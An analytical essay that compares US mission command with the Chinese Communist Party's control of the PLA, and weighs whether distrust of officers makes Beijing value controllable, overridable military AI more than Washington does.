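# Mission Command, Party Control and Military Demand for Controllable AI in the United States and China

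## What does the argument claim?

Mission command is a way of running an army in which superiors set the aim and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to carry it out. US forces teach it as doctrine. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party, which directs them closely from the top. Some analysts therefore expect China to care more than the United States about keeping military AI under control. They reason that a leadership that will not let its own officers improvise is unlikely to let a machine do so.

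If Beijing wants controllable systems for reasons of its own, foreign governments could negotiate limits on military AI without relying on Chinese goodwill. But the argument predicts how armies will treat machines from how they treat people, and a single contrast between the two militaries is weak support for that inference.

### Mission command and party control

Mission command began in Prussia. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of staff from 1857 to 1888, saw that one officer at a central point could no longer direct an army spread over a large battlefield, and the German drill regulations of 1888 turned this lesson into a rule, as Wortzel recounts in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024). A commander sets a goal, the resources and a time frame, and the subordinate plans the rest. The US Army's 2003 field manual, which Wortzel quotes, lists four elements of mission command: commander's intent,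 subordinates' initiative, mission orders and resource allocation. Commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. Under the manual, initiative must be "disciplined", so subordinates may choose the means but not the purpose. The manual also requires trust between the ranks.

Party control means the rules, committees and officers through which the Communist Party directs the PLA and checks its loyalty. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body chaired by Xi Jinping, is at the top. In units above company level, a political commissar, the party's officer, shares authority with the military commander. The two are formally equal, but Wortzel judges that the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions and awards and keeps the file on the commander's political reliability. Because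 the PLA's ultimate mission is to keep the party in power, an officer who acts on his own is a political problem as well as a military one.

Some PLA researchers nevertheless want their army to adopt mission command, because new technology and large amounts of battlefield data put growing demands on decision-makers. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly and incompletely, because Beijing strongly prefers central political control. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* summarises their work at the American research organisation RAND.

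### What military AI covers

Most of the public argument about military AI is over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human order. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon" means. Military AI also includes decision-support systems, as Vergun notes in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article for the Pentagon's news service. These systems sort information and propose options or targets to a commander, who decides.

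The US and Chinese militaries are both pursuing AI for command, including targeting and decision support. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the US Defense Department, announced an "Agent Network" of AI programs for battle management and decision support. The network is meant to extend from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. China's ambitions are about as broad. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites work by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who reviewed thousands of PLA procurement requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support.

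Drones and decision-support systems pose different control problems. An officer can stop a drone by calling it back or cutting its power. With a decision-support system, there is often nothing to stop. The danger is that a commander will accept a bad recommendation, and an off switch will not help him notice that it is bad. Lim reports that Chinese military writers use the same scale of autonomy as Western ones. A human "in the loop" approves each action, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. In every case, the practical question is whether a named person can override the system, meaning stop or redirect it in time.

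### Three official wordings

The American word for this kind of control is "governability," the last of five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and announced in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. NATO adopted the term in its 2021 AI strategy. The closest Chinese text from that period is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021).

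| | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The department's AI, in combat and outside it | All types of AI application | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| Required ability | To "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate" | The same detection, "appropriate human-machine interaction", and "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "Human control" and "human suspension at any time" |
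| Occasion for stopping | Unintended behaviour | Unintended behaviour | Any |
| Addressee | The department itself | NATO and its members | All countries |
| Holder of the override | Not stated | Not stated | A human, with no rank or office |

On its face the Chinese wording is the strictest, because a human should be able to suspend the weapon at any moment, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It is also the narrowest, because the demand for suspension applies only to "relevant" weapons, a word the ministry does not explain. Decision-support software falls outside it, although elsewhere in the paper the ministry asks for better "manageability" of AI technologies in general. The ministry treats human control as a "must", but countries need only make efforts toward suspension. The Chinese wording also lacks the American requirement that the system make unintended consequences detectable,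 so a person with the right to suspend a weapon may not know when to do so.

The Pentagon's principle has the opposite gaps. It covers all the department's AI and includes detection, but it provides for stopping a system only when it misbehaves. Other rules cover an officer who uses a well-behaved system for a bad purpose. NATO's version is looser, because it mentions disengagement only as an example of the steps that allies might take, and "appropriate" interaction could mean almost anything.

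None of the three wordings specifies who holds the override, although a mission-command army and a party army ought to differ most on this point. Under the Chinese text, it could be a lieutenant at a console, a theatre headquarters or Xi. Governments have argued over the underlying idea of human control for years at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治*, a Tsinghua University report by Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su on the coalition politics of "human control", describes considerable disagreement over what form human control over the use of force should take and how much is necessary.

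Chinese officials more often speak of controllability (可控), which partly overlaps with governability. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, that AI should remain "secure, reliable, and controllable", that humans should bear final responsibility, and that relevant weapons should stay under human control. Engineers build governability into a system, but controllability in this usage also covers human authority and responsibility. The 2025 document does not repeat the clause about suspension at any time, though it cites the ministry's 2021 paper as part of China's record.

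The status of the American text is also uncertain. The Pentagon now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection on its website. In January 2026 the Department of War told its digital and AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy, but it did not repeal the 2020 principles by name.

### The argument in four steps

Taken apart, the reasoning looks like this:

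1. The PLA delegates less to its subordinate commanders than US forces do.
2. An army that distrusts delegation to people also distrusts AI that acts on its own.
3. The PLA therefore pays more for control over AI, in money or in performance.
4. Mission command weakens the American demand for control, or changes what US forces want from it.

The claim that the PLA delegates less than the US military is about practice. It sounds like common knowledge, but an army's doctrine can encourage initiative while its generals micromanage.

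The argument depends most on the step from distrust of people to distrust of machines, and that step has the least support. Superiors distrust an officer because he may be incompetent, disloyal or ambitious for himself. A machine can also be incompetent, but it has no career or patron, so a ruler who doubts his officers might prefer it to them. On this view, called the substitution thesis, China's leaders want AI to make up for officers whose competence or loyalty they doubt. Lim finds the thesis in the work of Bresnick and his colleagues. Wortzel starts from the same rigid hierarchy and expects PLA personnel, including commissars, to depend more and more on automated decisions. Neither view contradicts the argument outright, since a leader could want a great deal of AI at headquarters and still allow it very little freedom at the front. But the argument needs a further reason why leaders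 who distrust their officers would also distrust AI.

The steps about price and mission command make the conclusion a comparison between the United States and China, so evidence about China alone cannot establish it. If American commanders paid just as much for control because they feared friendly fire or lawsuits, the conclusion could be false even if every statement about the party's distrust of its officers were true.

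### More control, or a different kind

The last step of the argument has two versions. In the first, mission command weakens American demand for controllable AI, so China wants it more than the United States does. In the second, mission command only changes American demand, so the two countries want different things. People easily confuse these versions, but the evidence for each is different.

On the "more" version, the PLA would give up more speed, range or money than American buyers faced with the same trade-off, in return for the assurance that it can stop the system. On the "differently" version, both would make such sacrifices, but they would want different people to hold control and would be guarding against different dangers. If a group of armed drones lost contact with headquarters, for example, US officers might want the drones to keep pursuing the commander's intent and the nearest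 officer to be able to call them off. PLA leaders might want the drones to halt, with a switch at theatre headquarters that the nearest officer cannot overrule. In that case, it would be odd to say that either side cares less about control.

The word "unintended" in the American and NATO principles obscures part of this difference. Governability protects against systems that do things nobody intended. The party also worries about officers whose intentions differ from its own, and such an officer could still use a perfectly governable weapon against the party's wishes. The PLA could therefore fully meet the Pentagon's definition without giving the party the control it wants.

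American policy also raises the question of who controls military AI. In its January strategy, the Department of War accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The department seems to have little demand for control over how AI systems behave, but it does want more control over how it can use them. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" and rules out models whose makers restrict lawful military applications, which would take that control away from the companies.

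The "differently" version is weak in its own way because two large militaries will always buy somewhat different things, and almost any difference can seem to confirm the claim. The claim becomes testable only when its supporters say beforehand who would hold the override, when, and against whom.

### What would count as evidence

Official statements are the easiest evidence to collect but the weakest, because governments give up little by making them and make them with an audience in mind. When Beijing's envoy presented the 2021 position paper to a UN weapons conference, he also opposed the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, explains the paper as an attempt by Beijing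 to present itself as a responsible power. Around the same time, China signed non-binding UNESCO guidelines against mass surveillance, but analysts at the American research organisation CNA wrote in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) that they did not expect it to abolish its own surveillance programme.

Chinese statements on military AI can vary with their audience. In March 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about Washington's demand for unrestricted military use of American AI. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. In both versions Jiang says humans must have primacy over military AI, but only the English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. A translator may simply have used the standard phrase, so counting such phrases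 as evidence of what the PLA wants partly measures translation habits.

Statements gain some value through repetition. China's disarmament ambassador was still asking for human control "at all times" in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Lim, who searched years of the CMC's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, treats its insistence on the human commander as evidence of the institution's public commitments and makes no claim about officers' private beliefs. He also finds that the newspaper and the procurement record diverge. The newspaper rejects replacing the commander with AI, but the purchases have led other analysts to suspect it.

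Rules are better evidence because they bind people inside the organisation and take up their time. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. However, the January strategy created a monthly board that can waive any non-statutory requirement, and it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. Defense One (2026) also counted "responsible AI" as a blocker. That goes a little beyond the text, which uses the phrase as the heading of a separate passage on ideological tuning and vendors' restrictions. The line about testing matters more for governability.

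Purchases show how a military spends its money, but a request for a prototype is far from a weapon in service, and an army can buy both tightly controlled and highly autonomous systems in the same year.

The best evidence would be cases where a military gave up performance for control. For example, a drone that attacks only while its radio link holds is easier to supervise but also easier to jam, and a targeting system that waits for a person's approval is slower. American policy is explicit on one such tradeoff. The Department of War wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them, which leaves little time for testing. To support the "more" version of the argument, a researcher would have to find PLA buyers who accepted such a loss on a comparable system where American buyers had refused it.

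## How far does each military delegate decisions?

A superior can limit a subordinate's authority either by making decisions the subordinate could have made or by requiring him to get a colleague's consent before acting. Accounts of the PLA often conflate the two. The commissar system mostly works by requiring consent, which divides authority within a unit, while Xi's personal command of the armed forces lets him make decisions himself. US doctrine rejects both practices, though American commanders have a reputation for making their subordinates' decisions.

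### Commander, commissar and committee

Every PLA Army unit of company size or larger has two chains of command, according to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper. The commander is responsible for tactics and operations. The political officer, called a commissar in brigades and larger formations, handles party work, morale, discipline and personnel files. Each reports to his own counterpart at the next level up, so the political officer does not answer to the commander he watches.

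In the PLA, neither the commander nor the political officer is supposed to settle a major question alone. The unit's party committee votes on it, with the political officer as secretary and the commander as his deputy, and both have to accept the result. The difference from American practice is clearest in planning. A US Army staff drafts a plan and the commander approves it. In the PLA Army, the party committee reviews the staff's draft and the political officer approves it for the party before the commander gives his own approval. According to Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026), the inner circle of such a committee has five or six leading members and decides on military affairs and logistics as well as political work. He is not the Jaehwan Lim who studied *PLA Daily*.

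In an emergency, the rules let the commander or the political officer decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. Critics say that two equal heads slow decisions in combat and may give subordinates conflicting orders. Yuhan Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent, and that having two heads in quiet times and one in a crisis is reasonable. He concedes that the PLA's idea of an emergency is vague. This probably matters more than he allows, because an officer who decides alone must later defend his choice to a committee whose secretary also reports on his loyalty. A cautious officer may therefore prefer to wait for a vote. Still, the exception is broad on paper. Stopping a malfunctioning weapon would nearly always count as an emergency, so one officer could presumably order it without a vote.

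Scholars disagree about how much power the commissar has over the commander. Wortzel writes that the commissar controls promotions. In the US Army paper's more cautious account, the commander recommends promotions and the political officer and committee approve them, but the political officer has no specific input into the commander's own evaluation. Yuhan Lim writes that the commissar passes his view of the commander's performance to the commander's superior. He also cites scholars who think commissars have always been the weaker partner, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees and because modernization favours officers who know how to fight. He considers the evidence for this uncertain. On any of these accounts, a PLA commander knows that a second officer's opinion of him reaches his superiors through a separate channel, which an American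 commander does not have to worry about.

Commissars also often have more military experience than their title suggests. Many began on the command track as junior officers, and in 1988 the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from its captain and directed the fight against Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef. Since 2018 the PLA Navy has let commissars serve as "mission commanders", a title once reserved for military commanders. A commissar with that background would slow a decision less than critics expect. The US Army paper was meant to find weaknesses that American forces could exploit, which may be why it emphasizes friction between commanders and commissars, although it also credits the system with cohesion and accountability.

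Sharing command within a unit does not move its decisions to a higher level. A brigade committee that votes on the brigade's plan still makes the decision at brigade level. Shared command could therefore coexist with a good deal of delegation from higher headquarters, so evidence of tight central control has to come from elsewhere.

### The chairman and the levels below him

Under the chairman responsibility system of China's Central Military Commission (CMC), the chairman personally has the final say over the armed forces, not the commission as a group. In every unit below the CMC, by contrast, a committee votes and its members share responsibility. Jaehwan Lim believes the system now channels operational authority through Xi Jinping, the chairman, and his personal staff, and that Xi may have come to see the commission as increasingly ceremonial. At the end of 2025, the CMC issued disciplinary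 regulations warning officers against implementing the system incompletely.

Xi can exert authority far down the ranks through skip-echelon command, in which senior leaders bypass intermediate commanders and give orders directly to low-level units. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect more of it if Beijing adopts mission command half-heartedly. Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), which draws on their full study, also associates it with Beijing keeping its present system. The two accounts are compatible because senior leaders distrust mid-level commanders in both scenarios.

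Skip-echelon command always takes authority from the middle commanders it bypasses, but its effect on the unit at the bottom is harder to predict. A theatre commander who directs one battalion can dictate its every move, but one who directs dozens has time to give each only a short order, which may leave a battalion commander more freedom than his brigade headquarters would have.

The centre also has less control than its formal authority suggests. In a January speech that the party journal *Qiushi* published in October 2026, Xi complained that some directives are not applied or are applied wrongly, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports. He was talking about the whole party, but the army has a similar problem. The CMC's new regulations warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Jaehwan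 Lim. PLA officers who cannot openly depart from an order can still falsely report that they carried it out. This gives them some freedom, but their superiors have not knowingly granted it, as they would under mission command.

### The purges

Xi clearly distrusts his generals. By the end of October 2026, five of the seven members of the CMC he formed in 2022 had lost their posts and party membership.

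| Member | Main post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains in office |
| Zhang Youxia | First-ranked vice chairman | Investigation announced January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | The party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
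| Miao Hua | Director of the Political Work Department | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025; joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

He Weidong was the first serving uniformed vice chairman of the Central Military Commission to lose his post since the Cultural Revolution (*China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads*, 2026). The party expelled him and Miao along with seven other senior officers. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (unrelated to the American research organisation CNA) called this the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era began (*China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*). The commission still had four serving members afterwards.

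On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli for serious violations of discipline and law. According to Jaehwan Lim, they were the last two members of the Central Military Commission (CMC) with substantial operational experience. On 28 August China's legislature removed them from the state CMC, which mirrors the party's, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo, the party's top body between full meetings of its Central Committee, approved the CMC's reports on both cases and expelled the two men from the party and the military, as announced in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

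The leadership accused the two generals of disloyalty and dereliction of duty as well as corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Corruption charges are routine in such cases, but analysts found the explicit accusations of disloyalty, including forming factions, unusual. Nobody outside the leadership can confirm why Xi removed the generals. Some analysts think both men told him that the PLA could not learn to fight jointly on his political timetable. If that is why he removed them, he punished the kind of professional candour that mission command depends on.

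The CMC still has only two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. In August, Jaehwan Lim noted that Xi could fill the vacancies at a single meeting of the Central Committee, and took his failure to do so as a sign that he could tolerate them. The committee met from 26 to 29 October, ratified 33 expulsions of civilian and military officials, and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but announced no new CMC members. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes Zhang as the only general left on the commission. A later report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *共軍反腐持續…軍委5人落馬剩習近平、張升民 選人用人要求對黨忠誠*, also lists only Xi and Zhang, and says the CMC has issued new rules for promoting officers who are "loyal to the party". The October meeting supports Lim's reading, although Xi may be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027, which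 will renew the leading bodies.

The gaps extend well below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026 (repeated in The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026). Jaehwan Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent occupants and nearly half have interim ones. Zhang Shengmin spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

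The effect of the purges on delegation at lower levels has to be inferred. An acting commander who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to ask permission before he acts. Jaehwan Lim summarises the views of three analysts, who expect different things. Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary, and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to push back against Xi. Rob Pierce expects the system to keep producing purges, and expects officers who fear visible failure to script their exercises and inflate their readiness reports. Christopher Nye thinks the purges break the informal networks through which officers deal with one another, which leaves Xi without honest information. All three are describing the upper ranks. The purges are strong evidence of what Xi thinks of his generals, but much weaker evidence of how much freedom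 a ship's captain or a battalion commander has on an ordinary day.

### PLA officers who want mission command

In 2022 four PLA officers published an article on mission command in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which advises the CMC directly. The lead author, Huang Changjian, was a colonel and assistant chief of staff of a group army. The other three worked at the PLA's National Defense University and its Air Force Command College. Wortzel describes their argument in detail.

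The four officers divide the American history of mission command into four stages. US Army regulations of 1905 directed officers to let subordinates decide how to carry out an order. The 1982 operations manual introduced the vocabulary that interests the four most, including "commander's intent" and the call to decentralise. They regard the 2003 manual as a fuller version and admire its twelve accounts of historical battles, which showed commanders using the method or failing to. The last stage consists of two publications from 2012. Wortzel thinks they missed the obvious question of why the US Army needed to explain the concept twice more if the 2003 manual was so clear. Perhaps its chiefs were unhappy with how officers applied it, or some officers resisted it.

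The Chinese officers argue that Western armies gain from the spirit and initiative of subordinate leaders. They cite Engels, who held that people and their will win wars, Mao on the skill of opposing commanders, and Xi's remarks about initiative. They even present mission command as an exercise in Marxist dialectics, since a subordinate must weigh the conflicting sides of his initiative. Wortzel reads all this as protection against party criticism. The officers imply that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt mission command, but they never explicitly recommend it, and their title presents it as a foreign theory with "implications".

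A 2021 *PLA Daily* article by Dong Wei described mission command in much the same terms as the US Army does. It justified mission command on the practical grounds that PLA forces will fight dispersed and in several domains at once, such as on land and in the air. The newspaper had also reported a 2018 live-fire exercise in which trainee sergeants performed all the functions of a missile firing unit, which it called a "baby step". Previously, the trainees had only carried out an instructor's orders at their own positions.

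Wortzel is sceptical, writing that mission command could hardly be further from PLA practice, where party groups hold sessions to criticise members who resist the party line. He notes that a PLA manual on joint mobile ground operations urges commanders to be flexible but mentions neither mission command nor commander's intent, and he concludes that the journal article does not amount to formal acceptance. The manual is weak evidence for that conclusion because it dates from 2015, years before the debate reached these journals. The speeches he relies on most for Xi's wishes are also old, dating from 2012 and 2013. He more convincingly infers from the article's publication that some senior PLA officers think the dual-command system may need rethinking. He expects a conflict between those officers and the party system.

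### RAND's three futures

RAND's *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?* (October 2025) is the fullest treatment of this debate and draws on Chinese military writings. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues judge that adoption of mission command will be uneven and incomplete, and they describe three possible futures.

In the first case, Beijing decides that centralised command cannot work in a modern war and trusts its officers with much more authority. The PLA becomes faster and harder to paralyse, and the old American tactic of attacking an enemy's command system becomes somewhat less effective. China's leaders might also become more willing to fight.

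In the second future, mission command develops only partially. Senior leaders like the idea, but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Some units experiment and perform well, while others exceed their authority, and in a crisis frontline forces could act without Beijing's approval. This is the future in which the authors expect more skip-echelon command. It may also be the most dangerous for the party, which would have given up some control without getting reliable initiative in return.

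In the third, political control and institutional resistance keep the present system in place, and decisions stay slow and inflexible.

The paper also warns that even in the first future, the commander and the commissar would share authority, and the PLA's habit of micromanagement might leave frontline units with "autonomy in name only".

Defense News reports that special operations forces and warships in distant waters show signs of mission command, while nuclear, space and cyber forces would probably stay under tight control even after partial adoption. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the outlet that ample evidence shows Chinese strategists advocating mission command and that some units are trying it in some exercises, but that nobody can yet tell how widely. This is the main limit of the study, because military writings are good evidence of what PLA researchers recommend but not of who makes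 decisions on a given ship. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also explained that advocates promote the idea to the party by offering decentralised execution with party control "when it matters".

*China's Command Revolution*, a Harvard doctoral dissertation, reaches a more favourable conclusion, drawing on Chinese textbooks, journals and press reports, and on cases from PLA history and recent operations. It disputes the common expectation that a party army must be rigid, and argues that the PLA can allow more initiative within limits while remaining centrally controlled. It holds that Chinese leaders adjust the style of command to the domain and the level of warfare, according to what they stand to gain or lose. That fits the units RAND identified. A destroyer off East Africa cannot usefully wait for instructions on every encounter, and a mistake there would do Beijing relatively little harm, whereas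 unauthorised initiative in a nuclear missile brigade would be catastrophic.

RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020) contrasts the US Navy's centuries-old culture of mission command with a Chinese navy whose command system has historically reflected the party. Operating farther from home is now pushing the Chinese navy to give its captains more independence, but their chain of command remains unclear. *The People's Liberation Army's Command and Control*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, explains that responsibility for operations outside China's theatre commands is split. An office of the Joint Staff Department runs peacekeeping, while navy headquarters runs antipiracy and evacuation missions, and this division has caused confusion. A captain who is unsure who his superior is might act on his own or wait for two headquarters to agree. Neither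 would be mission command, because he would have no commander's intent to work from.

### American doctrine and American practice

US Army doctrine gives commanders sole authority over their units. Legal advisers, chaplains and senior sergeants support the commander but do not share command. Yuhan Lim argues that the contrast with China is smaller than it looks, because American commanders already work under non-military constraints. Military lawyers restrict their options, and State Department diplomats advise senior commanders on foreign policy. But an American commander can overrule the foreign policy adviser and take the consequences, whereas a PLA commander who loses a committee vote is supposed to accept the result.

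The US Army's current doctrine on mission command, the 2019 edition of ADP 6-0, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The notable additions to the four elements in the 2003 manual are competence and risk acceptance. Both place demands on the superior, who must train subordinates until he can rely on their judgement, then let them act knowing that some will get it wrong. A general who wants initiative but punishes every error is not practising mission command, even if he uses its terms.

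Defense News writes that today's US military embraces mission command "in theory at least" and mentions frequent concerns about micromanagement, but it gives no figures on how often superiors interfere. Wortzel raises a question, which remains unanswered, about the repeated rewriting of the doctrine. The rewriting also suggests that officers do not fully practice mission command, since armies do not usually need to explain a practice three times in a decade if their officers already follow it.

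Technology has made it easier for senior officers to interfere. A drone can send live video of a small unit's fight to a distant headquarters, where a senior officer who can see the same street as the platoon leader will be tempted to direct him. Leaders can still watch without taking command. During the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama and his advisers followed events from the White House while Admiral William McRaven ran the operation from Afghanistan. The White House chose not to interfere, although the technology would not have prevented it from doing so.

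Some American forces are centralised by design. For decades, Air Force doctrine prescribed "centralized control and decentralized execution". One air commander allocated aircraft across a whole theatre, and crews decided how to fly their assigned missions. In 2021 the service revised this to call for "distributed control", partly because it could no longer assume that a single headquarters would survive or stay in contact. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the crews' job is to confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out. For these weapons, US practice looks much more like party control than mission command, although the person in charge is an elected president rather than a party chairman.

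### How large is the difference?

The claim that the PLA delegates less than US forces survives, but the gap varies a great deal with the level of command.

| Level | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Only the president can order use | Central leaders keep tight control | Small |
| National and theatre command | Theatre commanders decide within aims that civilian leaders set | Xi has the final say, with a two-man commission and many acting commanders below him | Large |
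| Brigade and battalion | One commander decides, sometimes with unwanted help from above | Party committee votes on major decisions, and two officers share command | Large in rules, uncertain in practice |
| Companies and small units | Doctrine expects initiative from lieutenants and sergeants | Early training experiments | Probably large, on thin evidence |
| Distant warships and special forces | Strong tradition of independent command | Signs of mission command | Narrowing |

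The evidence is strongest for the theatre level and above. Xi has removed most of the people he might have delegated to, and he did not replace them in October 2026, which makes it less plausible that this is a temporary lapse. American presidents also dismiss and overrule generals, but a US theatre commander has established authority of his own, and no officer on his staff has the job of reporting on his political loyalty.

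At brigade and battalion level, the rules differ just as clearly, but differences in behaviour are harder to judge. The PLA's emergency exception could give a confident commander considerable freedom, while a nervous American general with a video feed could take nearly all freedom away from his subordinates. Comparing only the American manual and the party's regulations therefore exaggerates the gap. Estimating by how much would require records from exercises in both armies that show who made which decisions and how long they took.

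The two militaries also differ in why superiors interfere. American superiors usually interfere because they think they would make a better decision. PLA superiors may have that reason too, but the party also wants to know that officers are loyal, and tactical skill doesn't show that. More training could eventually close the part of the gap that comes from doubts about skill. Closing the rest would require the party to trust armed officers it isn't watching, and the expulsions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it has been moving the other way. The AI argument's premise is most reliable for systems that serve theatre headquarters and large formations, but it is nearly useless for nuclear forces, where both countries already reserve the decision for the top leadership.

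## Why would distrust of officers raise the value of controllable AI?

Xi clearly distrusts many of his senior officers, but the argument about AI holds only if he also distrusts machines. Two bodies of scholarship help assess that argument, one on how governments get soldiers to do what they want and the other on how rulers organise armies they fear. Neither supports it as much as its proponents might expect.

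### Soldiers as agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and the person who carries it out an agent. Delegation is difficult because the agent has his own interests and usually knows more about the work. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this idea to civilian governments and their armed forces in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). According to *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his approach suits African democracies, Feaver describes soldiers as "working" when they do what civilians want and "shirking" when they do not. A general can therefore shirk without being lazy, for example by energetically pursuing the wrong goal or by exaggerating the cost of an operation he would rather avoid.

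In Feaver's account, civilians want the military to protect them from foreign enemies, which requires competent forces that carry out orders. They also want to keep political control, including the power to choose which decisions to leave to the military. An army can provide protection while undermining political control, for instance by winning a battle that the government did not want to fight.

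The two goals correspond fairly well to the two worries about military AI. Governability mostly serves the first goal, while the party's fear that the wrong officer might control a weapon relates to the second. But Feaver developed his theory from American cases, and American civilians also want to make the decisions. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that a democracy cares less about control than a party state does.

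Feaver writes that civilians can watch their soldiers by restricting the tasks they delegate, screening candidates for promotion, relying on outside watchdogs, carrying out regular audits or taking authority back. He also pays more attention to punishment than other theorists of delegation, who tend to take it for granted. A soldier decides whether to shirk partly by guessing whether anyone will notice and whether the civilians will dare to punish him. The punishments Feaver lists range from closer monitoring to Stalin's purges.

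Most of the monitoring tools have a counterpart for AI. An army can limit where a drone may attack, test it before buying it and audit its records afterwards. An override corresponds to taking authority back, which Feaver treats as the most intrusive kind of monitoring. Punishment has no counterpart, since scrapping one drone does not make the next behave better. A ruler who governs his generals through fear of expulsion would lose that tool if he replaced them with machines, and would have to rely more on testing and overrides. An American president would lose less, because he relies less on fear to begin with. This is a modest reason to expect distrustful rulers to want overrides.

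The cost of control weakens the effect of distrust. The more expensive monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be, according to the summary of Feaver's theory in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. With AI, an override often reduces speed or range, so even a suspicious ruler may decide to do without one.

Feaver doubted that his theory would fit countries where the army does not accept the government's right to punish it. *Agency Theory* disputes this, arguing that monitoring and punishment are possible wherever a civilian government is more than a front for the military. China's generals have submitted to expulsion without visible resistance, which meets Feaver's condition. But he also assumes that civilians and soldiers are separate groups, whereas Chinese generals belong to the party that supervises them, and the most senior sit on the CMC.

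### Rulers who fear their armies

*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) explains why some rulers deliberately weaken their own forces. The skills that win wars also help officers seize power. A general who wins battles probably has loyal troops and the respect of other officers, and a large exercise gives him an excuse to move units close to the capital. Rulers who face both a foreign enemy and a possible coup nearly always deal with the coup first, because it can remove them in a day, while most other threats give them time to respond. Talmadge compares armies on four practices, and the PLA does not fit neatly into either of her types.

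| Practice | Army organised to win wars | Army organised to prevent coups | PLA under Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | On merit | On loyalty, with a bias against proven commanders | New rules stress loyalty, and Xi has removed the CMC's last members with substantial operational experience |
| Training | Realistic and frequent, in small and large units | Restricted, especially near the capital | Large exercises, some with fabricated results |
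| Command | Decentralised, with one clear commander | Centralised, with the ruler directing key units himself | Centralised at the top, with two officers sharing command in each unit |
| Information | Officers share it freely | Officers cannot confer freely and avoid reporting bad news | Political officers report through a separate channel |

Training is the practice least consistent with coup prevention. A leader who feared a coup above all else would be unlikely to let his forces rehearse large joint operations around Taiwan, as the PLA has done repeatedly since 2022.

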